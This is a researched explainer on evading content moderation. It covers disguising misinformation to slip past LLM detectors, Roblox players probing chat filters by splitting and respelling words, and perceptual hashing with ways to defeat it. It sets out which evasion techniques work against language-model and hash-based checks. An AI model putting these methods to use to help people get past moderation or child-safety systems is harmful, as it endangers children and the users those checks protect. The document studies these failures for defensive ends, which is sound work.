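The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that OpenAI's GPT-4o classified them all as misinformation. GPT-4o then identified the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its classification. One of the researchers disguised these words by hand, starting with the most influential, to make five versions of each sentence. These versions changed about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the sentence, so each had roughly one more disguised word than the last.

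The 700 items consist of twenty sentences, each disguised in seven ways at five levels. The disguises were respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as another real word, abbreviation, emoji, paraphrase, code words, and sound-alikes such as "Kovit".

Seven language models then did two tasks. In the detection task, a model decided whether a statement contained misinformation. In the understanding task, it tried to restore the original words, and the researchers counted a statement as understood if the result was at least 95% similar to the original. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Qwen3-VL 32B and Grok 4.1 Fast.

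Respellings and sound-alikes hid very little. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements when five words were respelled as non-words, and it could restore most of the altered words at every level. Most of the other models' detection rates stayed above 50% throughout. The researchers attribute this to familiar conventions, such as "3" for "e". Respelling is thus one of the weakest disguises against a language model, even though it is the one that most easily defeats a word list.

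Code words were the most effective way to avoid detection, and with four in a sentence, 80% of the statements got past GPT-4o-mini. But the models also lost the meaning of code words almost immediately. The table shows how many code words it took for each model's success rate to fall below one half, based on fitted curves.

| Model | Restoring the words | Detecting misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 1.71 |
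| GPT-4o | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 2.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.50 | 2.23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.17 | 1.67 |

In all seven models, code words became unintelligible before they escaped detection. This is an extreme version of the "better detector" case, with b well below c. With the two curves published for GPT-4o-mini, the formula gives a maximum product of only about 0.03, so code words would be nearly useless if human readers were like GPT-4o-mini.

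People on TikTok use code words and understand one another. The values of b were probably low because the researchers made up the substitutions for the experiment, so the models had no community to learn them from. These values apply to a reader who meets a code word for the first time and shares no background with the writer. The scoring also required recovering each word almost exactly, which a reader often doesn't need to do to follow a sentence.

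A detector's failure also matters less in these conditions, because a sentence does little harm if nobody can tell that it is about masks and oxygen.

Emoji gave a different result for some models. Claude's detection rate never fell below one half, but the rate at which it restored the words did after about 2.7 emoji. A model may therefore flag a message as suspicious without working out what it says, which might help a moderator but not a reader. The paper suggests that detection and reconstruction rely on partly different signals.

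### Problems with the thresholds

The exact numbers are uncertain because two of the paper's tables differ. For GPT-4o-mini, one puts the detection threshold at 3.70 code words and the other at 2.71. The paper's text uses the lower figure, which also fits the 80% evasion rate at four code words somewhat better if the curve is equally steep in both cases. Restoration fails at 0.85 code words, which is below both figures.

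The paper also uses the term Majority Understandable Modulation for two different thresholds. The formal definition refers to the point where readers stop understanding, but the caption of the opening chart refers to the point where models stop detecting. For code words, the two thresholds differ by at least half a word and sometimes by more than two. Anyone who used the chart to estimate how many code words readers can tolerate would get a figure that is much too high.

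The understanding thresholds for Ministral and Qwen are also identical to four decimal places for five of the seven disguises. Two models of different sizes from different companies are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the table may contain a copying error. Some of the curves hardly fit the data. For example, GPT-4o's understanding threshold for words respelled as non-words is about −0.95, which would mean that it failed to understand even undisguised messages.

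The general pattern is more reliable than the thresholds. Detection declined significantly as disguise increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, including all seven for code words, according to the paper's text (its table marks 45). But these results come from only 20 English sentences on one subject, and a real writer would not have GPT-4o's list of the words that gave her away.

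### How human readers compare

The experiment's largest limitation is that it used language models instead of human readers. Tests with people suggest that this underestimates how heavily a message can be disguised before readers can no longer understand it.

Readers can recover a message even when most of its letters have been altered. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) asked six people to restore English sentences in which software had swapped letters for similar-looking symbols. Even with 80% of the characters altered, the participants got at least 93% right on average. When the only change was an added accent mark, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% for unaltered sentences, where they still made copying mistakes.

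A disguised word is much easier to recognize in a sentence than on its own. Someone who sees only "ban" can't know that it is a disguised "man", but the rest of a sentence may make this obvious. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) therefore treats its ratings of single altered words as a lower bound on their legibility in context.

A more recent test compares people with language models on more heavily disguised text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, collected disguised Korean text from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com and worked out the rules people used. They applied two to four kinds of disguise to each sentence in their dataset, including changes to sounds, letter shapes, alphabets and the order of syllables. Three native speakers then restored 500 of the sentences.

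The native speakers scored 82.1 out of 100 on chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters match the original. GPT-4.1 scored 52.6 after seeing five examples, and a version of Qwen2.5 that the researchers had trained on such sentences scored 36.3. The gap was smaller on BERTScore, which is designed to compare meaning. The people scored 95.6, GPT-4.1 scored 87.2 and Qwen2.5 scored 77.9. GPT-4.1 thus kept more of the meaning than of the exact wording, which is another reason to think the 95% rule in the COVID-19 experiment was too strict.

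How well readers understand unfamiliar vocabulary depends on who they are. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested 100 expressions that children use online. The 24 participants aged 11 to 14 understood the basic meaning of 98% of them, the 12 professional moderators 72%, and the 18 parents 68%. Four language models scored between 58% and 68%. For expressions less than three months old, the parents' score fell to 31%.

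These expressions are slang, and most didn't arise to get past a filter. The children also had an advantage because children's interpretations were the standard for correct answers. Even so, the gap of 26 percentage points between children and professional moderators is hard to explain by scoring alone. The language models did about as well as the adults, so they may be reasonable stand-ins for outsiders but not for members of a community.

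None of these researchers measured how quickly human readers, whether members or strangers, lose a message as the number of code words rises. Without that measurement, nobody can say where b lies for a real audience, or how much a better detector would hinder the people who write to get past it.

### Code words that models have already seen

Language models do much better with established terms than with new ones. In *Simple LLM Based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (2024), Fillies and Adrian Paschke gave GPT-4 algospeak terms from earlier research, including the study of TikTok creators. GPT-4 recovered about 79% of them when given only the term and more than 98% when also given an example sentence. It had probably seen many of these terms in its training data, since journalists had been writing about algospeak for some time.

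The wording of the prompt also matters. For *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), researchers asked GPT-3 about dogwhistles, which are phrases that carry a hidden meaning for one political group. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' in-group language, notes that GPT-3 did better when the prompt included cues such as a definition of a dogwhistle. In the COVID-19 experiment, the detection prompt asked only about misinformation and told the models not to add assumptions. A platform could instead tell its model that the writer may be using a code, and give it the account's earlier posts and the replies. The newest models in the experiment date from late 2025, and later models may recognise more.

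Language models are still likely to learn code words later than the communities that use them. A term that a group adopted last week may not be in any training data, but for now only the group's members will understand it.

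## Trial and error against a filter that shows its decisions

The formula for the best amount of disguise assumes that a writer knows how likely the check is to flag each version of her message. TikTok's creators mostly had to guess, but players on Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, can find out by trying. Roblox's filter checks each chat message before other players read it and has traditionally replaced whatever it blocks with hash marks. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), these marks help users understand that something they typed is not allowed. They also let a player change one thing, resend the message and see within seconds whether the change worked.

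### What a visible mask gives away

Suppose one word in an eight-word message is on the filter's word list. If the filter rejects the whole message, the sender learns only that something in it was unacceptable. She would need three more messages to find the word by testing half of the remaining candidates each time. If the filter masks only that word, she knows immediately which word to disguise.

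Repeated attempts can also defeat a filter that rarely misses. Suppose each new version of a message has an independent 2% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after ten attempts and just over half after 35. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks one respelling may block the next ten, but a sender who learns from what the filter masks should do better than one who guesses blindly. Once a version passes, the sender and everyone who saw it can reuse it.

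A silent filter, like the one that hid messages on WeChat, would let the same versions through, but the sender wouldn't know which. Hiding messages silently works less well in a conversation than on a public feed, because the other person can mention that nothing arrived. Delayed penalties are also harder to learn from than immediate masking, because a player who loses access to chat on Friday can't easily tell which of the week's messages was responsible. But by then other players have read all of those messages, whereas masking would have hidden the blocked words from them.

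Roblox has another reason to show its decisions, which is that "oftentimes people don't know the rules" (Roblox, 2025). It introduced real-time warnings in May 2025. In its experiments with text chat, warnings and time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%. The drop in filtered messages may not reflect better behaviour, because players who had become better at disguising their words would also trigger the filter less often. The drop in penalties suggests that behaviour did improve somewhat, unless disguised abuse also attracted fewer reports.

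The platform can also learn from retries, because blocked attempts can help it find the ones that got through. In late 2024 Roblox began using a classifier trained to detect attempts to share or request personal information, such as phone numbers and usernames on other apps. To find new training examples, Roblox (2025) sampled users whom the classifier had flagged in some conversations but not in the ones that followed. Some of these users had probably kept trying until they found a loophole. Human reviewers labelled the samples, which Roblox then used to train the classifier.

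### Two million messages from four games

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) examines what players do after the filter masks their messages. Roblox gives researchers no direct access to its chat data, so Kaushik and Hasan recorded the chat window on public servers and transcribed it with text-recognition software. They made 336 hours of recordings in 2024 and 2025, covering four popular games: Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP.

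The researchers collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%, and the share ranged from 3.0% in Adopt Me! to 6.3% in Berry Avenue. Roblox says it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content users uploaded between February and December 2024. The two figures may measure different things, since Roblox's also covers images and audio, and the company may not treat every masked word as a violation. The researchers' count of masked messages is also approximate, because their software often misread hash marks as the letter "H" or the number "4".

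Kaushik and Hasan chose 94 players with at least seven masked messages each and read 12,612 messages closely, stopping when further players revealed no new techniques. Players most often split a blocked word or sentence over several lines. They also reworded the sentence, respelled the word, replaced letters with symbols or digits, or used a code word, which in these messages was always a short substitute for an insult. The researchers use the term "probing" for trying several forms of a blocked term to find out which one passes. Players sometimes complained about the filter while doing this.

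In one harmless case, a player wrote, in ruder words, that they needed to use the toilet in someone's lab, and the filter masked much of the sentence. The player sent it again with a stray full stop and a shortened spelling of the rude word, and it appeared in full. Because the player had made both changes at once, they couldn't tell from the result which one had worked.

The categories overlap, and the paper uses the same exchange to illustrate both splitting and code words. Some of its examples don't show players reacting to masking. One player wrote "d8ing" for "dating", but the published excerpt shows no masked line before it, so the player may simply write that way.

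The study can't show what share of players try to get round the filter or how often they succeed, because the researchers chose users whose messages it had often masked. The sample probably also leaves out the most skilled users, because someone whose first disguise works never accumulates seven masked messages. The study also didn't compare this filter with a silent one, so it can't show that visible masks increase evasion.

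The hash marks also hid the original words from the researchers, who had to infer those words from what the player wrote next and couldn't tell which masks were mistakes. On Roblox's English test set, its personal-information classifier caught 98% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable messages. Roblox users send about 6.1 billion messages a day, so the same error rate in live chat would mean about 61 million wrongful flags daily. A child who rewrites an innocent message after being wrongly flagged would look much like someone evading the rules.

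### Meaning spread over several messages

Splitting works because a message-level filter scores each line separately. Suppose a filter for film spoilers acts on any line that scores at least 0.8, and "the butler did it" scores 0.95. A player sends "the butler", "did" and "it" as three lines, which score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. None reaches the threshold, but everyone in the chat can still read the sentence.

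The meaning of a message can also depend on what another speaker said. The word "nine" may be a game score or a child's age, depending on the question before it. ROOST, an organisation that shares open-source safety tools, points out that asking which school someone attends reveals no personal information but may be an attempt to get some. Grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to exploit them, can develop over weeks of friendly messages. Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, acknowledged in The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) that the company's filters tended to focus on a single line or a few lines.

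Kaushik and Hasan looked for such cases by dividing their whole collection into 38,856 conversations of 50 messages. Two annotators labelled a random sample and judged 287 of its 1,967 English conversations unsafe, about one in seven. These conversations had already passed through Roblox's filter. The standard may have been strict, because the researchers' instructions to language models put even mild swearing, such as "damn", in the most serious category.

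The best of the four models the researchers tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, found about 72% of the unsafe conversations (the paper gives both 72.4% and 71.43%), but only about 32% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. These figures apply to the search for unsafe chat, not to the close reading of the 94 users. The researchers used the model to select conversations for people to read, so false alarms mainly meant extra reading, but the missed cases mean that some kinds of harm may be absent from their findings. The low precision also shows that having the surrounding conversation isn't enough to make a model's flags reliable. If a platform had used this model to block messages automatically, about two-thirds of the blocks would have been wrong.

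Roblox has had better results with a classifier trained for a narrower task. The second version of its personal-information classifier scores a message together with the surrounding chat, including other people's messages. Roblox reports that this version's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 90.5% on an internal test, compared with 63.4% for the first version. Context probably accounts for part of this improvement, but Roblox also added training data and ran automated attacks to find weaknesses.

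The first version had scored 94% on an earlier internal test. Its score fell to 63% on the newer test, perhaps because users had found new disguises, or because Roblox had chosen harder examples, including conversations that can't be judged from one person's messages.

For patterns that develop more slowly, Roblox uses a system called Sentinel. It compares each message with two collections, one of ordinary chat and one of messages that moderators removed for endangering children (Roblox, 2025). A message closer to the second collection gets a higher risk score. Sentinel then measures how much a few high scores skew the distribution of a user's scores over time, because an average could hide a few worrying messages among many friendly ones. For example, if 97 messages score 0 and three score 1, the average is 0.03, the same as if all 100 messages scored 0.03, but only the first distribution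 is skewed.

Trained analysts review the cases Sentinel flags. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel contributed to about 1,200 reports to NCMEC and accounted for 35% of the child-endangerment cases Roblox detected. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* gives a later figure of nearly 70%. Users get no immediate sign that their risk score is rising, so Sentinel is harder to probe than a filter that masks words. However, the messages that raise the score may already have reached a child.

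### What closer checking would cost

Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox judge conversations instead of single messages, but they acknowledge that doing this for everyone could be unsustainable. If a filter reprocesses the last 50 lines each time a new one arrives, it processes each line about 50 times. At 6.1 billion messages a day, it would process about 305 billion lines daily. The filter also has to be fast. Roblox's personal-information classifier receives more than 200,000 requests a second at peak and answers at least nine in ten of them within a tenth of a second.

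A conversation window is also weak against phrases split across messages, because the earlier pieces are already on screen when the last one arrives. The filter can mask "it", but readers who have seen "the butler" and "did" will guess the rest. To prevent this, a platform would have to delay messages or remove lines after people had read them.

The researchers therefore suggest reserving slower models, and perhaps human moderators, for users who have had more than a certain number of messages masked. This would cost much less than using them for everyone, since a small share of users accounted for most of the masking. It would also catch some innocent players whose spelling or slang repeatedly triggers the filter, and miss people who disguise their messages well from the start. Someone who expects closer review could open a new account, a problem that other platforms try to address with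 account-level signals.

Because these users persisted, Kaushik and Hasan infer that Roblox mostly judges messages without considering the sender's history. Their recordings can't establish this. A warning to another player might not appear in the chat window they filmed, and their software reconnected to a server every hour, so it may have lost track of many players before any penalty took effect. Roblox says it warns and then temporarily blocks players who repeatedly try to send blocked messages. Sentinel, which uses a player's history, was also running by late 2024. The recordings do show that masking often failed to stop these players in the short term.

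Of their proposals, combining fixed rules with language models would take the least computing power. Rules and approximate matching could catch familiar respellings quickly, leaving the models to handle harder cases such as grooming. Loose matching can block innocent words, as happened with "grape" and "drape", and it can't reassemble a split sentence unless it checks several lines together. Still, the combination is a sensible way to handle well-known disguises.

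### How Roblox has changed its chat

Roblox already combined rules with small specialised models, and in March 2026 it added very large language models for messages that the small models classify with low confidence. Roblox says very large models are too slow to check every message in real time and often produce more false positives. Sending them only the uncertain cases limits both problems, but a disguised message that the small models classify as safe with high confidence never reaches the large ones.

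Roblox says the combined system is better at detecting letters replaced with numbers or symbols, and that it reduced missed messages about personal information by a factor of 20. The company doesn't give the starting rate or explain how it found the messages its filter had missed.

In the same update, Roblox began replacing profanity with milder wording instead of hash marks, so "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". The sender can still see what was unacceptable, so a determined player can keep experimenting. But someone who only wanted a teammate to hurry has less reason to try again, because the teammate can now read the request. The replacement also makes it harder for other players to guess the original word. At launch the feature covered only profanity, so it didn't address retries by people seeking phone numbers or other personal information.

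Kaushik and Hasan also recommend better tools for reporting abuse. They suspect that players lose faith in reporting when they see someone carry on chatting after the filter has masked that person's messages. Roblox's *Major Updates to In-Game Reporting Tools* (2026) describes a simpler reporting process and notifications that tell players when a report leads to action.

Other changes restrict who can talk to whom. Roblox now requires an age check for chat and generally limits conversations to people of similar ages. This can protect a child even when the filter misses a message, if the age check is accurate and the limits work. But in August 2026, Australia's online safety regulator found that adults could still contact children on Roblox (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more child*).

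Roblox does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* includes no comment from the company. Kaushik and Hasan were still disclosing their findings to Roblox when they wrote the paper. In an earlier response to a lawsuit by Louisiana's attorney general, Roblox (2025) said that no system is perfect and that "bad actors adapt to evade detection".

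The recordings predate the 2026 changes, so they can't show whether the newer filter is harder to get past. The newer filter's performance also depends on the language. The 98% detection rate for personal information applies to English. In *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, Al Shouk (2026) reported in November that Roblox had disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

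## How perceptual hashing recognises copies of known images and videos

Platforms often find pictures and videos easier to moderate than chat messages, because people keep uploading the same files, while a chat filter has to judge sentences nobody has typed before. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a guide from Britain's communications regulator, describes hash matching as a possible primary means of detecting known illegal images and videos. A platform needs to keep only the files' fingerprints, or hashes, and it can share these with other companies.

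### Why an exact fingerprint isn't enough

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from every bit of a file. Identical files always produce the same code, but changing one pixel produces a completely different one. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) explains that this prevents attackers from learning anything about a file from its code. It also means that comparing codes can't show that two pictures are nearly identical.

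Files often change without anyone trying to hide them. Someone may save a photo in another format, or a messaging app may compress it. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), an Australian police test of Facebook's matching software, points out that some of these changes are a by-product of the services people use to share files.

A perceptual hash, by contrast, gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. The software first shrinks the picture and usually removes its colour. It then measures coarse features, such as which parts are lighter than the rest, and turns the measurements into a fingerprint of fixed length. Finally, it searches the database for any fingerprint within the threshold distance.

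### A 16-bit example

Suppose a platform wants to recognise a photo of a dark tower against a bright sky. Its software shrinks the photo to a four-by-four grid and gives each square a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the average brightness is 120, each square above 120 becomes a 1 and every other square becomes a 0, which makes a 16-bit fingerprint.

One square in the third row has a brightness of 121, above the average of 120, so it becomes a 1. When someone compresses the photo, that square's brightness drops to 119 while the average stays the same, so the square becomes a 0. The other squares also change slightly, but none crosses the average. The table compares the two fingerprints with that of an unrelated photo of a white plate on a dark table.

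| | Top row | Second row | Third row | Bottom row | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 1101 | 1101 | 1001 | 0000 | – |
| Recompressed copy | 1101 | 1101 | 0001 | 0000 | 1 |
| Unrelated photo | 0110 | 1111 | 1111 | 0110 | 8 |

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Here it is 1 for the copy and 8 for the plate. Fingerprints of unrelated pictures agree on each bit about half the time, so we would expect an average distance of 8. With a threshold of 2, the check would flag the copy but not the plate.

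A 16-bit fingerprint is too short for real use. Of the 65,536 possible fingerprints, 137 are within two bits of the tower's, so a random fingerprint has about a 1 in 480 chance of matching it. If the database held 10,000 pictures, an unrelated upload would match about 21 of them by accident. Longer fingerprints make such matches much rarer.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* divides perceptual hashes into those that cut a picture into squares, those that turn it into waves and those that use machine learning. The best-known hashes include one of each kind.

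Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. It has never published the algorithm, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) describes the likely steps. The software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping square blocks. For each block, it measures how strongly the brightness changes in four directions. This gives a fingerprint of 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits in total. People usually compare fingerprints by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the numbers. Steinebach knows of no official threshold for a match, so users have to choose their own.

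Facebook's PDQ first reduces a picture to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels, according to *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023). It then uses a calculation called the discrete cosine transform to describe those pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine detail. PDQ discards the fine detail, which contributes little to what people see, and keeps a 16-by-16 grid of numbers describing the rest. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and the others become 0s, which produces a 256-bit hash. PDQ's developers consider two pictures a confident match if their hashes differ by 30 bits or fewer, while the hashes of unrelated pictures differ by 128 bits on average. In Cole's example, compressing a picture changed two bits, resizing it changed 10 and cropping it very slightly changed 18, while a different picture's hash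 differed by 120.

Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, which a second step compresses to 96 bits. The network was trained to give similar-looking pictures similar lists. It wasn't trained to recognise abuse, so NeuralHash is still a way of finding copies and not a trained classifier in the sense used here. In 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to check photos on people's devices for known child abuse imagery, but it withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, though its current purpose is undisclosed.

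Facebook released PDQ as open-source software in August 2019, so anyone can test it. There is much less public evidence about PhotoDNA, even though more than 150 organisations use it. Researchers have had to run it from leaked code.

### Changes that ordinary users make

*Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) applied common changes to 250,000 Flickr photos and compared the hash of each changed photo with the hash of its original. The table gives the average share of bits that differed.

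| | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy compression | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Reduction to a thumbnail | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Light crop | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| Unrelated picture | 50.0% | 49.7% |

PDQ's threshold of 30 bits is about 12% of its fingerprint. Compressed copies and thumbnails usually differ from the original by far fewer bits than that, but cropped copies usually differ by far more, and a mirrored copy differs about as much as an unrelated picture. Cropping and mirroring have this effect because each bit depends on where things are in the frame. Mirroring the photo of the tower would change four of its 16 bits, which is over that example's threshold, although a person would recognise the tower at once.

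The hashes of watermarked copies differ from those of the originals by about 26 bits on average, so many must differ by more than 30. In the Australian police test, PDQ missed just over half of the pictures after the researchers added a large opaque logo, but it recognised 99.96% of the pictures when they only changed the file format. The test used 225,887 images from real investigations, so PDQ's resistance to format changes is well established.

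NeuralHash did better on average, but this helps only if the system using it treats hashes that differ by a few bits as a match. Only 49% of the compressed photos and 1% of the cropped ones kept exactly the same NeuralHash.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compare a wider range of methods in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They altered 2,000 product photos in 35 ways and used the altered copies to search for the originals among 98,985 pictures. They set each method's threshold to allow about one false match in ten million comparisons. PDQ matched 49.5% of the copies to their originals. The best of the neural networks trained to detect copies matched 75.5%, but its fingerprints are 32 times as long as PDQ's.

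These percentages depend heavily on which changes the researchers chose. Every method handled compression, resizing and changes of colour or brightness almost perfectly, so a test with more of those would have produced higher scores. But after a moderate crop, PDQ never ranked the original first, while one neural network did 98% of the time. When the picture was a small part of a screenshot, no perceptual hash found it and the best neural network found it only 18% of the time, because a fingerprint of the whole screenshot mostly describes what surrounds the picture.

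Mirroring and quarter turns are easy to handle because PDQ can compute fingerprints for all eight resulting versions of an upload and compare each with the database. This raised its detection rate in the benchmark to 54.6% without adding false matches. Cropping is harder to handle because there are so many possible crops. Dalins and colleagues calculated that, even with the extra fingerprints, PDQ would need a threshold of nearly 60 to catch cropped pictures, which would increase the risk of false matches.

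These researchers all tested changes that people make for ordinary reasons. Changes computed specifically to defeat a hash are a separate, harder problem.

### Accidental matches

A looser threshold lets in false matches, as shown by the results of *MONET* (2026), a project to build a collection of images for training image generators. *MONET* used a 64-bit hash to remove duplicates. Pictures whose hashes differed by at most two bits were visually indistinguishable copies. At four bits, the matches still showed the same image, with slight changes in resolution or colour. At larger distances, unrelated pictures with a similar layout began to appear among the matches.

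PDQ can match different pictures by accident because real pictures resemble one another. If its bits were all independent coin tosses, the chance of two random pictures' hashes being within 30 bits of each other would be around 1 in 10³⁸. The catalogue that Kazempourradi and colleagues used contained near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phone models, which they removed before the main test. When they put these back and counted them as different items, PDQ needed a much stricter threshold to avoid false matches, and the share of altered copies it found fell from 49.5% to 21.4%.

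Portraits cause a similar problem. In theory, someone would need about 281 trillion pictures to expect two with the same 96-bit NeuralHash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested only about 65,000 portraits and found several pairs of unaltered pictures that shared a hash but looked different to a person. Apple reproduced the results. The 65,000 portraits make about two billion pairs, so such matches are still rare, but a large platform that checks a million uploads against a database of a million pictures makes a trillion comparisons. Even one accidental match in every two billion comparisons would then produce about 500.

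This casts doubt on the very low error rates quoted for these systems. The European Commission has estimated PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid, in which he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. They also found different-looking portraits whose PhotoDNA fingerprints were very close. Apple's estimate of one in a trillion was for the yearly chance of wrongly flagging an account, and Apple would have required several matches before reviewing an account. A platform could also reduce the harm from accidental matches by having a person check each match before reporting the user.

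Simple pictures can also cause false matches. In its 2022 annual report, the Internet Watch Foundation described recurring trouble with grids, a type of preview image, whose fingerprints sometimes match those of plain repeating patterns. PDQ gives each picture a quality score partly to identify images too uniform for a useful fingerprint.

### Matching video and sound

One way to match videos is to compare fingerprints of individual frames. A system called vPDQ computes a PDQ fingerprint of a frame at regular intervals, such as once a second, and measures what share of the new clip's frames have a close match in a known video. It can therefore recognise part of a known video if the frames haven't changed too much.

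Facebook developed TMK+PDQF with Italian academics and released it alongside PDQ. This software also takes account of timing. It converts a video to 15 frames a second and describes each frame with the numbers that PDQ would normally reduce to bits. To compare two videos, it first does a quick check of the average of each video's frame descriptions. If the averages are similar enough, it compares a larger set of averages that give different weights to different moments, and it declares a match if these are also similar enough.

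In the Australian test, TMK+PDQF easily recognised videos after changes in format or size, but did much worse after someone added a title screen, probably because the title changed the averages and delayed everything after it. A news programme might add a title without trying to evade a filter.

The two systems also have different weaknesses. In the 2026 benchmark, TMK+PDQF ranked the right video first for 99% of simulated screen recordings, while vPDQ never did. But the benchmark used only 120 known clips of five seconds each, and a real phone recording of a television may be shakier and more distorted than a simulated one. Both systems failed completely when a clip appeared as a small window inside another video.

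A platform can also recognise a video by its sound when the picture has changed. Chromaprint, a music-matching program, records which of the 12 musical notes are present from moment to moment and turns the pattern into a series of numbers. Another program, audfprint, picks out the strongest frequencies and looks for a recording in which they occur at the same intervals. In the benchmark, Chromaprint identified every five-second excerpt, while audfprint identified 92%. But Chromaprint identified only 27% of recordings mixed with equally loud music, compared with 88% for audfprint, and 45% of simulated re-recordings, compared with 85%. Neither program worked well when the pitch was changed.

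### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Hash matching couldn't have stopped the broadcast, because the video was new. Facebook's classifiers didn't detect it either. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), Facebook vice president Rosen attributes this partly to a shortage of similar footage to train on. He adds that a classifier would also have to distinguish such an attack from live streams of violent video games, or reviewers would be swamped with false alarms.

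Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and none reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, but by then about 4,000 people had viewed it and someone had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan.

Facebook then made a fingerprint of the original so that its software could remove similar-looking uploads automatically. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), another company statement, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these, or about 80%, before anyone could see them, and removed the rest after they had appeared on the site. The 80% excludes any copies that Facebook missed.

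In this case, Facebook had banned every copy regardless of the post's purpose, including excerpts in news reports and copies in posts that condemned the attack.

The main difficulty was the number of versions of the video. Facebook found more than 800 that were visually distinct. Rosen writes that a core group worked together to upload versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people unintentionally made the video harder to match by filming a television with a phone or recording their computer screen. Websites seeking visitors also cut and re-recorded it in various formats. Some people shared it to promote the killer, and others out of curiosity or to denounce him.

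Facebook didn't publish how many of the 300,000 late removals were deliberate evasion, and some may not have been disguised. Facebook would have had to find each new version of the video before it could fingerprint it and block further copies, so some copies could have gone up before then. The 1.5 million removals average fewer than 1,900 for each of the 800 versions, although a few versions probably accounted for most of the copies.

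Facebook added an experimental system that compared soundtracks to find versions that its picture matching couldn't recognise. A phone recording of a television may be tilted, blurred and badly cropped, but its sound can still be much the same. Rosen doesn't say how many copies Facebook found this way.

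## Tests of perceptual hashes against deliberate image changes

The people who edited the Christchurch video had to guess which changes would get past Facebook's matching. Someone with a copy of the hashing software can compute a new fingerprint after each change and see how much it differs from the original. Since 2021, several research teams have used this feedback to test the main perceptual hashes, and most of them managed to keep nearly every image they tried from being matched. One team concluded that the hashes are robust, largely because its tests allowed far fewer attempts.

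### Why tolerance makes a hash easier to attack

A perceptual hash changes gradually with the image so that it can recognise altered copies, but this also lets an attacker see whether he is getting closer to his goal. With a cryptographic hash, a near miss looks like any other failure, so nobody can work towards a chosen code step by step. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues write that people in the field never expected perceptual hashes to withstand attack, and that PDQ's specification includes an explicit warning about this.

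An attacker can alter an image whose fingerprint is in the database so that it no longer matches, or alter a harmless image so that it matches one in the database. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) calls the first "detection avoidance" and the second a "targeted second pre-image".

Hiding a listed image is usually easier than making a harmless image match one. PDQ hashes have 256 bits, and at the recommended threshold two images match if their hashes differ by 30 bits or fewer. An attacker can therefore hide a listed image by changing any 31 bits of its hash. A harmless image's hash starts about 128 bits away from a listed one, so to force a match the attacker has to flip about 98 of the bits that differ.

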